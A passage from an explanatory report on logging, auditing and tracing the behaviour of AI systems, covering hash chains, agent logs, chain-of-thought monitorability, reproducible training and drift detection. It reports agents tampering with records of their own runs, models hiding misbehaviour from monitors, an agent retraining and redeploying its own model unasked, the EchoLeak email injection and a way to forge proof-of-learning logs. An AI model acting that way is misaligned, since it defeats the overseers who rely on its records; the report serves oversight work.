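The lender sends the last fingerprint, 51, to an outside auditor. Later, a manager changes B's score from 0.60 to 0.10 to make it look as if B had barely qualified. The calculation for the second record now gives 7 × 27 + 10 = 199, so its fingerprint should be 99. If the manager leaves the old 49 in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. If the manager replaces it with 99, the third calculation becomes 7 × 99 − 92 = 601. The last fingerprint is then 01, which does not match the auditor's 51.

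With this toy function, someone can easily change a record without changing its fingerprint, since adding exactly 1.00 to a score leaves the last two digits unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

The match with the auditor's number proves that the three records haven't changed since the lender sent the fingerprint, but they could still be inaccurate. The chain would be intact even if the lender had recorded the wrong checkpoint identifier or never logged a fourth decision. The lender can also rewrite or delete anything it has added since it last sent a fingerprint, which is a reason to send fingerprints often.

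The system itself may try to alter its log. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs. The independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering their written reasoning. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the log, or at least the fingerprints, where the agent has no permission to write.

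### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a program that runs code. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an agent's log as inputs and outputs with an execution loop between them. In each turn of the loop, the model's text typically triggers a tool call, and the result becomes part of the input for the next turn. A run can take a handful of calls or thousands, and sometimes several agents work at once.

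How the operator stores a long run makes a large difference. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each step adds 500 tokens, and the model receives all the earlier text every time. The last input is 500,000 tokens long. An operator who saves the whole input at each step stores

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 250 million tokens,

or about a gigabyte of text. Saving only what each step added takes about 2 megabytes. But many harnesses shorten the input along the way by deleting or summarising old text. The log then also has to show what the harness removed and when, or nobody will be able to work out what the model had in front of it at step 700.

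Most existing tools record individual operations well. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how researchers produce, organise and analyse agent logs. Logging methods commonly retain inputs, outputs, timings and costs. Fewer retain the agent's reasoning or its permissions, and links between agents are often missing. If the lender's assistant asks a second agent to confirm A's employment and that agent emails an employer, the log may show only that an email went out, and not which request prompted it or whether the agent was allowed to send it.

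Engineers usually preserve the link by giving each operation an identifier and recording the identifier of the operation that started it. They can then trace the email back to the assistant's request. Timestamps alone would not be enough if the second agent were handling a hundred applications at once.

Most of the logging methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed are built into the agent's own software. They have access to context such as the agent's current plan, but they miss whatever happens outside that software. Other methods record traffic at a boundary. One of these, AgentSight, runs outside the application and observes the agent's effects on the operating system and its exchanges with the language model. It can detect operations that are missing from the agent's own log, but someone then has to work out which step of the task each operation belonged to. Only a few methods combine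 the two kinds of record.

When the record lacks an agent's reasoning, a method called Watson can infer possible reasoning afterwards from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent never produced the inferred text. It may suggest a useful hypothesis, but an investigator should not treat it as part of the log.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows how much an explanation can depend on the parts missing from the record. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that public advisories describe what happened but not why the assistant complied. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the difference and followed them anyway. They argue that to find out, investigators would need the email,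 the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

### The draft standard on AI system logging

International standards bodies are trying to make such records more uniform. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on AI system logging numbered 24970, describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, an event type code, the recorded data and an indication of severity. Events that can trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests, model drift and human interventions.

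The draft requires logging functions to let people connect related events and entries, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. It recommends ("should") rather than requires ("shall") that entries carry timestamps and, where feasible, appear in the order of the events. The order of events can determine the outcome for a system that learns, as it did for A.

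Risk also determines which events an organisation has to log. This keeps costs down, but someone has to anticipate what will be relevant. According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The log may therefore lack the details needed to explain a fault that nobody foresaw. For a model whose weights change in use, the safest choice is to record the checkpoint identifier with every decision, even those that don't look risky at the time. The identifier takes up only a few bytes, and nobody can reliably recover it later if it wasn't recorded.

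Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the text had just reached the final draft stage and was not yet finalised. The German standards body DIN still lists its national version of the text as a project (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. It also covers logging and is meant to connect the international text with European law.

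### The conflict with privacy

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a decision usually contains a lot of personal information. The lender's log contains A's income, debts and credit file. An agent's log may contain a user's emails, passwords and browsing history. The longer the operator keeps these logs, the more people a leak could harm, but once the operator deletes them, nobody can reconstruct the decisions.

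Developers currently resolve the conflict mostly by limiting how long they keep records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation begins or when the agent does riskier work, such as handling purchases.

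This approach relies on someone noticing the problem in time. An attacker may plant small pieces of text in an agent's memory over many months, none of them harmful alone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that even a legal minimum retention period of six months may run out before anyone recognises such an attack. It argues for recording the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm. It also points out that the rules name no specific fields for tool calls, writes to memory or tasks that one agent hands to another.

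Removing names gives limited protection, because A's combination of income, debt and application date may still identify A to anyone who knows these facts. Deleting them would remove information the engineer needs, so restricting access is often more useful. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, and that developers keep more complete ones to share with investigators on request.

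Hash chains also allow deletion. The lender can store A's details separately and put only their fingerprint in the chain. If it later erases the details, the chain still works and shows that a decision took place at that time. The lender should add a long random number to the details before calculating the fingerprint, and erase that number along with them. Otherwise someone could try every plausible combination of income and debt until one produced the same fingerprint.

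### Written reasoning as a kind of log

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before giving an answer. The model generates this text, so it can be incomplete or misleading like any other text the model produces, and it may not accurately explain why the system did what it did. The other log entries are made by software that records what happened, and they don't include an explanation.

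To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to a particular answer. In the cases where the hint influenced the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 such cases (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The older, related model DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 74.8%.

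Those figures depend partly on the judge, a language model called Sonnet, which decided what counted as an acknowledgement. A second, two-stage method of judging raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's score from 89.9% to 97.6% but lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%. The broad finding that reasoning often omits a real influence is more reliable than any model's exact score.

When the logged reasoning does not mention a possible influence, that influence is less likely but not ruled out. Suppose a hint decides 200 of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning never mentions the hint when it had no effect. At an acknowledgement rate of 69.7%, the reasoning omits the hint for about 61 of the 200 influenced answers and for all 800 others. The hint therefore decided 7% of the 861 answers whose reasoning omits it. That share is 13% for the model with the lowest acknowledgement rate and 2.5% for the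 model with the highest. In real use, nobody knows how often an influence decides the answer, and the influence may be one that no researcher has tested.

Which text the operator keeps also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models' reasoning and their visible answers can differ in what they acknowledge, and that the size of this difference varies strongly between models. An operator who saves only the answers may lose an acknowledgement that appeared in the reasoning. The paper also cites an earlier Anthropic study in which the rate of acknowledgement was as low as 25% for some types of hint. In other research it cites, probes of models' activations indicated that some models had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

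Written reasoning can still be very useful for catching misbehaviour, which is easier than fully explaining a decision. If an agent's reasoning contains a plan to cheat on a test, an overseer can act on it without knowing what else influenced the agent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind that post, scores monitoring by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that raises an alarm every time scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

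Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Training is one source of the fragility. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which strong pressure on the content of a model's reasoning led the model to hide undesirable behaviour. A developer who trains a model to write acceptable reasoning may therefore get a log that shows fewer problems but is less informative.

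More recent evidence suggests that these records are becoming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assessed how oversight was likely to change, drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties underlying monitorability are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of the decline was faster than expected.

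Models can now do more without writing down their working, and the written record does not include those unwritten steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning when researchers instruct them to, although they struggle to sustain this over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In a simulated test, monitors that examined only actions missed a larger share of unauthorised actions by recent models than by earlier ones. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

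Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of observation. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Such a model's logs from testing may be a poor guide to its logs from real use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

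### Which of the four questions a log can answer

A complete log shows what a system did. If the operator has also kept the weights, engineers can use the log to test explanations of why, by changing one item and running the case again. In the lender's scoring program, if they reduced A's debt from 1 to 0, the score would be −0.08 × 2 = −0.16, and the program would still refuse A. If they restored the debt and used the weights from before B's default, the score would be 0.2, and the program would approve A. The update therefore changed the decision from approval to refusal.

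Engineers can also test a language model by removing a retrieved document or restoring an earlier version of the instructions, then running it again. This can show that an item mattered, but not how the model used it. The test can also miss a cause. If either of two documents was enough to produce the answer, removing them one at a time doesn't change it, and both appear irrelevant.

Saved checkpoints help explain how the system came to behave as it does. Suppose its answer to one case changed once, from approval to refusal, during a year of hourly checkpoints. An engineer can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that does not contain the change, and repeat. This finds the hour of the change, out of 8,760, in at most 14 tests. But the log of decisions does not show which of that hour's training examples caused the change.

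No log can record what the system will do next. Past cases help estimate how the same version will treat similar ones, but another update can make the estimate wrong, as B's default did for applicants like A.

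## Can a behaviour be traced back to the training that produced it?

Once an engineer has narrowed a change in behaviour down to one hour of training, they can rerun that hour with some of the examples left out. If the change disappears, the missing examples caused it. The engineer can find a single responsible example among 1,000 in about ten runs by repeated halving, the method that located the hour. But this works only if a rerun with nothing left out reproduces the original weights. Otherwise, the engineer can't tell whether a difference came from the missing examples or from rerunning the training.

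### Why a rerun can give different weights

Rerunning the training requires the same starting weights, the same data in the same order, the same random seeds and the same software. Even if developers record all of these, the rerun may still produce different weights because computers round numbers.

Most AI software uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. After every addition, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, so the order of the additions matters. In the standard 64-bit format,

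(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The format cannot store 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly. In the first calculation, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3, and the excess remains in the final total. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5, so there is no excess. A lender that approved every total above 0.6 would approve an applicant under the first order but refuse them under the second.

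In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines measured how far such differences can spread in a language model's answers. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, with the temperature set to 0 so that the model always chose the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers kept diverging after that because each token becomes part of the input for the next one.

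Thinking Machines found that the answers varied because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software divides up its long sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers made the software add the numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose thousands of cores may finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines ruled this out here by showing that the same multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time.

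The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the fixed order. The second figure fell to 42 seconds after the researchers improved one component. Without such a fix, an engineer who reruns a logged request with the right checkpoint, settings and seed may still get a different answer.

### Repeatable training

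The order in which cores finish can matter in training, unlike in answering. To calculate how each weight should change, software often lets many cores add their results to a shared total as each one finishes. *DASH* (2026) reports differences on the order of 0.0001 between the adjustments calculated in identical passes, and none when the software enforces an order. Each later step starts from slightly different weights, so the gap can widen. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in this way can produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model can fail on examples it used to get right.

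Rounding also affects reinforcement learning, which needs data from the current version of the model, as at Cursor. Usually one program generates the outputs and another computes the updates. The two round differently, so they are in effect running slightly different models. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this mismatch. Training went smoothly when they either applied a standard statistical correction or made the two programs match exactly.

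Others soon reduced the slowdown from computing answers in a fixed order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, brought it down to about 34% and helped extend the approach to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large commercial model whose developers enforced repeatable arithmetic in training and in use, with what they call minimal overhead. More recent work aims to keep every digit the same when the hardware changes. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses reinforcement learning when the work is divided differently among chips, and *CertiSum* (2026) addresses low-precision training across platforms.

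Repeating a training run exactly on the same machines therefore mostly takes engineering effort. This repeatability can give a developer a reliable baseline for removing examples and retraining. An outsider who doubts the developer's account of the training needs more than repeatability on the developer's machines, because they probably have different ones.

### A training run that outsiders can repeat

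*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from the company Gensyn, is the most complete attempt so far to let outsiders check a language model's training. The team trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips over about a month. They distinguish determinism, where one machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine give the same result. For reproducibility, they had to specify several details that developers normally leave to the hardware.

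| Source of difference | Why the result changes | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Order of long sums | Rounding depends on the order | Used one order on every chip |
| Multiplying and then adding | Some chips round once, others twice | Always rounded twice |
| Numbers very close to zero | Some chips replace them with zero | Always replaced them |
| Random numbers | The same seed gives different numbers on different chips | Computed each number from the seed and its position |
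| Data order | It changes with the number of machines | Numbered the data in one fixed sequence |

Three-digit decimals illustrate the second row. The exact product 1.11 × 1.11 is 1.2321. A chip that rounds this to 1.23 and then subtracts 1.23 gets 0, while a chip that rounds only at the end gets 0.0021.

Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint of the model's state after every step. An auditor can load a checkpoint, repeat the training from there and compare fingerprints. One chip can do the work of all 48 by taking their shares in turn. For most of the run a step took 28 seconds, but a single equally fast chip would need about 22 minutes for each of those steps and more than three and a half years for the entire run.

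Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps. Together, the auditors would eventually have to check every step, because if the developer had tampered with one of the 80,957, all the others would still pass. An auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have a 1.2% chance of finding the bad one. A single bad step could matter because, according to the paper, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

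The guarantee makes training much slower. With all six of Gensyn's machines at work, ordinary software processed tokens 5.2 times as fast, or about 6.7 times as fast when the comparison includes the fingerprints that the real run computed at every step. Partly because of this slowdown, the developers used a tenth as much training data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. DeepSeek's overhead is much lower, but its guarantee is weaker, since the company needs repeatability only on hardware it controls.

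If every step passes, the published data and code are enough to produce exactly these weights, so a backdoor cannot have come from undisclosed data. It could still come from a harmful document among the 400 billion published tokens, and someone would have to find that document. The auditor also relies on Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library.

### Approximate proofs and how to forge them

An earlier method accepted small differences between machines. Jia and colleagues proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), as a way for a developer to show that it had really done the work of training a model. During training, the developer saves checkpoints along with a list of the data used between them, signatures of that data, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the logged training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership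 Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test for each step as

d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where wᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ the logged data, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and ε the tolerance. The lender could log its original weights, B's default, and the new weights of −0.08 and −0.76. A verifier who repeats the update gets the same two numbers, so the distance is zero. For a large model, the verifier can save money by repeating only some of the steps.

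The tolerance leaves room for forgery. Suppose a thief steals a model with a single weight of 1 and invents a training history for it. The thief writes down 101 checkpoints, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and logs a learning rate so small that training hardly moves the weight. With a tolerance of 0.02, every step passes even though the thief has done no training. For example, a verifier who reruns the step from 0.37 gets about 0.37, which is close enough to the logged 0.38. A careful verifier would be suspicious of such a learning rate, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that the scheme's weaknesses go deeper than earlier attacks had suggested. Donaghy and colleagues add that approximate checks could miss a backdoor. Exact fingerprints remove the tolerance that this forgery exploits.

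Even an exact match doesn't always identify the data. B's default lowered the lender's income weight by 0.48 and its debt weight by 0.16. Now imagine a wealthier applicant, C, with an income of 8 and a debt of 2⅔, who repays. C's score is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 and the target is +1, so the update is

income: 0.1 × (1 − 1.6) × 8 = −0.48

debt: 0.1 × (1 − 1.6) × 2⅔ = −0.16

C's repayment changes the weights exactly as B's default did, so the lender could record C in the log instead of B and every calculation would still be correct.

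This would matter to B, who may want to know whether the lender used B's record, but not to someone who only wants to know how the program treats people, because both histories produce the same program. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) builds on proof-of-learning logs to show why "unlearning", the removal of an example's effect from a model, is not always well defined. If training without a person's data could have produced the same model, the model's weights alone cannot prove that the developer used that data.

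Substitutes like C are easy to find for two weights and presumably very hard to find for 1.6 billion. OPEN-1B's developers also have little freedom to choose them, because the seed and the published files determine the order of the data. A company that trains on its users' data can't publish it. The company could let an auditor examine the data privately, but once a user has some of it deleted, an exact replay stops at the first step that used the deleted data, and the auditor could resume only from a later checkpoint.

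### Retraining that nobody ordered

These records are complete only if every change to the weights passes through the process that writes them. The security company Irregular, in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), tested a case where one did not. The same openly available model powered both an application that translated ordinary requests into a made-up query language and a coding agent that maintained the application. The application initially got none of its test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem. They did not mention training, but they gave the agent access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version.

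The agent concluded that the shared model was at fault, retrained it and deployed the new version, replacing the model behind both the application and future copies of the agent. Not every attempt reached deployment, since capable models proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it.

A manager reading the maintenance request would have expected a change to the application's code. The training data, if the agent kept them, would be wherever the agent had left them. The safest place to detect a change to the weights is where the server loads them. If the server computes a fingerprint of the file at each load and compares it with the approved version's, it will detect a replacement no matter who made it. The fingerprint doesn't show what caused the new behaviour, so training tools also need to save their data and settings automatically, somewhere the agent cannot edit them.

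Some changes may have no training data to save. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes models that edit their own weights without training. To trace such an edit, an investigator would need a record of it and of the session in which the model made it.

### Estimating what one example did

When the training history is complete, an engineer can measure an example's effect by removing it and retraining the model. Doing this for every document used to train a large language model would take millions of training runs. Training-data attribution methods avoid most of those runs by estimating each example's effect.

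Influence functions are the classic method. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing example z changes those weights by approximately

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. Training on z moves the weights towards values that reduce the loss on z. Removing z shifts them the opposite way, and the shift is larger in directions where the average loss curves less. The estimated effect on a particular output is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight.

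The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is a model with one weight, m. If the loss for a number z is ½(m − z)², the average loss is lowest when m is the mean, 5. For z = 9, the gradient is m − z = 5 − 9 = −4. The curvature is 1 and n is 3, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will change m by −4/3. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

The prediction falls short because the formula takes the rate at which the mean changes when 9 counts slightly less, and applies that rate until 9 doesn't count at all. The mean moves faster as 9 loses weight, because 2 and 4 make up more of the average. The predictions for removing 2 or 4 fall short for the same reason.

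| Number removed | True change in the mean | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1/3 |
| 9 | −2 | −4/3 |

Every prediction is two-thirds of the true value. For a mean of n numbers the fraction is (n − 1)/n, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible. Even with three numbers the ranking is correct, and an engineer may need only the ranking to decide which examples to inspect.

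Influence is harder to estimate for neural networks. OPEN-1B's Hessian, with about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, is far too large to compute and invert, so practical methods approximate it. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a network has many possible minima. In 2021, Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied an approximate method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Checking many of the estimates by retraining models that large would take an impractical amount of computation.

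On smaller models, researchers can check estimates of how training data affects outputs. They retrain on many random subsets of the data and calculate how closely the order of the predicted outputs matches the order of the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In *MAGIC*, a 2025 paper, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported that for large neural networks the existing estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. Their own method scored close to 1 when they removed small parts of the data. It follows the effect of each example through the actual sequence of updates instead of assuming that training had reached a minimum. This takes much more computation, and the method has to work back through the whole run for each output it explains.

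*MAGIC* also requires a run that the researchers can repeat exactly, so reproducible arithmetic is useful for more than catching dishonest developers. When two identical runs can produce different models, there is no single answer to what a model would have done without one document, and the document's effect may well be smaller than the difference between the runs. If the seed, the order of the data and the order in which numbers are added are all fixed, there is one answer to check a prediction against.

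### Searching the training data for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that also occur word for word in a language model's output, then ranks the documents that contain them. It does not estimate how those documents affected the output. With a sorted index called a suffix array, it can find a phrase among four trillion positions in about 42 comparisons.

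OLMoTrace finds training documents that share exact wording with a model's output, so anyone can check a match by opening the document and comparing the text. Influence estimates are harder to check and can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. OLMoTrace doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the full training data, which few developers publish.

A match is weaker evidence than it looks. The words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in" probably occur in many documents, and removing any one of those documents might not change the output. The model might also have produced a common phrase without being trained on the document at the top of the list. A behaviour such as refusing a certain kind of request can come from thousands of examples that share no wording with the refusal.

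Small edits can also hide a real source. If a model has learned the line "total = price * quantity + shipping" and writes "t = p * q + s", the program does the same thing but almost none of the text matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method, HST, on a scale where 100 means the true source always ranks first. The changed names had broken the text into short fragments that many unrelated documents also contained.

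Text matching is therefore most useful for quotations, distinctive facts and copied code. The lender's program outputs only a score, so there is no text to match.

### Attribution when the model keeps learning

Influence functions rely on the fact that the minimum of an average loss doesn't depend on the order of the training examples, just as the mean of 2, 4 and 9 is the same in any order. A continually learning model usually isn't at a minimum, so the order of its examples matters, as it did for the lender.

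Suppose a program starts with an estimate of 0 and moves halfway towards each new training example. If the examples arrive as 2, 4, 9, the estimate goes to 1, then 2.5, then 5.75. Without the 9 it would have stayed at 2.5, so the 9 contributed 3.25. If they arrive as 9, 4, 2, the estimate goes to 4.5, then 4.25, then 3.125. Without the 9 it would have ended at 2, so the 9 contributed 1.125, just over a third of what it contributed when it came last.

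There are two reasons for the difference. The 9 pushed the estimate up by 4.5 when it came first, but by only 3.25 when the estimate had already risen to 2.5. The later updates then halved the first push twice, from 4.5 to 1.125. In a neural network, the effect of removing the example at step t on the weights at a later step T is approximately

J(T) × … × J(t+1) × (learning rate × the example's gradient at step t)

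Each J describes how one later update shrinks, enlarges or redirects a small difference in the weights. In the halving program, every J is ½. In a large network, each J is a very large table that depends on the weights and data at that step, so an accurate calculation needs the history of every update since the model trained on the example. An attribution can also become wrong as training continues, because each new update adds another factor to the product.

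In a system that learns from the results of its own decisions, removing an example can change which data arrive afterwards, and even a perfect replay of that history leaves this out. After B's default, the lender refused A's second application, and it would refuse the third too. Without the default, A would have received the second loan. A's next score would then have been 0.60 if A had repaid the loan and −0.40 if A had defaulted, in which case the lender would have refused the third application anyway. Whether B's default caused the refusal of the third application therefore depends on whether A would have repaid a loan that A never received.

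## How can anyone tell that a model's behaviour has changed?

Someone has to notice a change before anyone looks for its cause. Developers know when they release an update, and they can run the old and new versions side by side. Customers and regulators usually have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the weights or code. They may not know about an update.

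### Tests before and during a release

A regression test runs each new version on cases where the developer already knows what should happen. For example, the lender could keep the applications of ten customers who repaid their loans, and require every new version to approve at least nine of them. The version that B's default produced would refuse all ten, so the lender could keep using the old version.

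Testing a language model for changes takes many test cases, and the average score can understate how many answers changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. As many as 8.2% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right. Random sampling probably explains some of these changes. Even so, developers learn more by comparing the versions case by case than by comparing two averages.

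In a staged release, the developer first gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares their results with everyone else's. Both groups use the product on the same days, so a holiday or a news story can't explain a difference between them. Users also send the new version requests that nobody thought to include in a test. But real users bear the risk, and the developer has to be measuring something that would reveal the problem, and some updates have gone wrong after passing such checks.

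### A drift detector, step by step

A system can also get worse without a new release. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that nobody specifically intended, and a drift detector looks for it in results as they arrive. The largest family of detectors tracks the model's error rate, according to the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). One of the best known of these is the Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) still counts it among the field's most foundational benchmarks.

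The method works with any model that makes a prediction and later receives the right answer. After i examples, p is the share of predictions that were wrong, and

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

estimates how far p might be off by chance. The detector remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, called p(min) and s(min). Once it has seen about 30 examples, it follows two rules:

- If p + s reaches p(min) + 2 × s(min), it issues a warning and starts saving new examples.
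- If p + s reaches p(min) + 3 × s(min), it declares drift, and the program trains a new model on the examples saved since the warning.

If the error rate falls again before the second threshold, the detector treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the lender's model gets 40 of its first 400 loan predictions wrong. Then p is 0.10 and s is 0.015, so the warning threshold is 0.130 and the drift threshold is 0.145. Now a large local employer closes, and the model gets 30% of its new predictions wrong.

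| Loans so far | Errors so far | p | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 0.100 | 0.1150 | Lowest value so far |
| 430 | 49 | 0.114 | 0.1293 | No alarm |
| 440 | 52 | 0.118 | 0.1336 | Warning |
| 470 | 61 | 0.130 | 0.1453 | Drift |

The detector needs 70 loans to detect that the error rate has tripled, because the 400 earlier loans still count towards p. If 4,000 loans had come before the change, it would need about 200. A later method, ADWIN, reduces this delay by using a window of recent results that grows while the results are stable and shrinks when they change.

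Gama and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data in which the correct rule suddenly reversed. A neural network finished with an error rate of 48.9% without the detector and 1.9% with it. A perceptron, a simpler model, improved only from 12.6% to 11.5%. On real Australian electricity prices, the detector cut a decision tree's error rate in forecasting the following week from 23.5% to 19.9%. Training on the best possible period, which the researchers could find only by looking at the answers, gave 19.0%.

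These detectors depend on getting the right answers, preferably soon. A loan may take months to default, and the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so an auditor has to score the outputs in some other way.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A conventional statistical test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate if the auditor runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. An auditor who runs 20 such tests independently on an unchanged model has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm.

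*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated a common method of monitoring language models, which re-tests a rolling window of scores at the 5% level after each new observation. The method raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

The auditor could instead fix the number of prompts at 4,000 and look at the results only at the end. This controls the error rate but wastes money when a change is obvious after 100 prompts. A sequential test lets the auditor look after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

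### Testing by betting

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for auditors with black-box access. In one scenario, a regulator has certified a model M and later wants to know whether the model the company now offers, M′, still behaves the same way.

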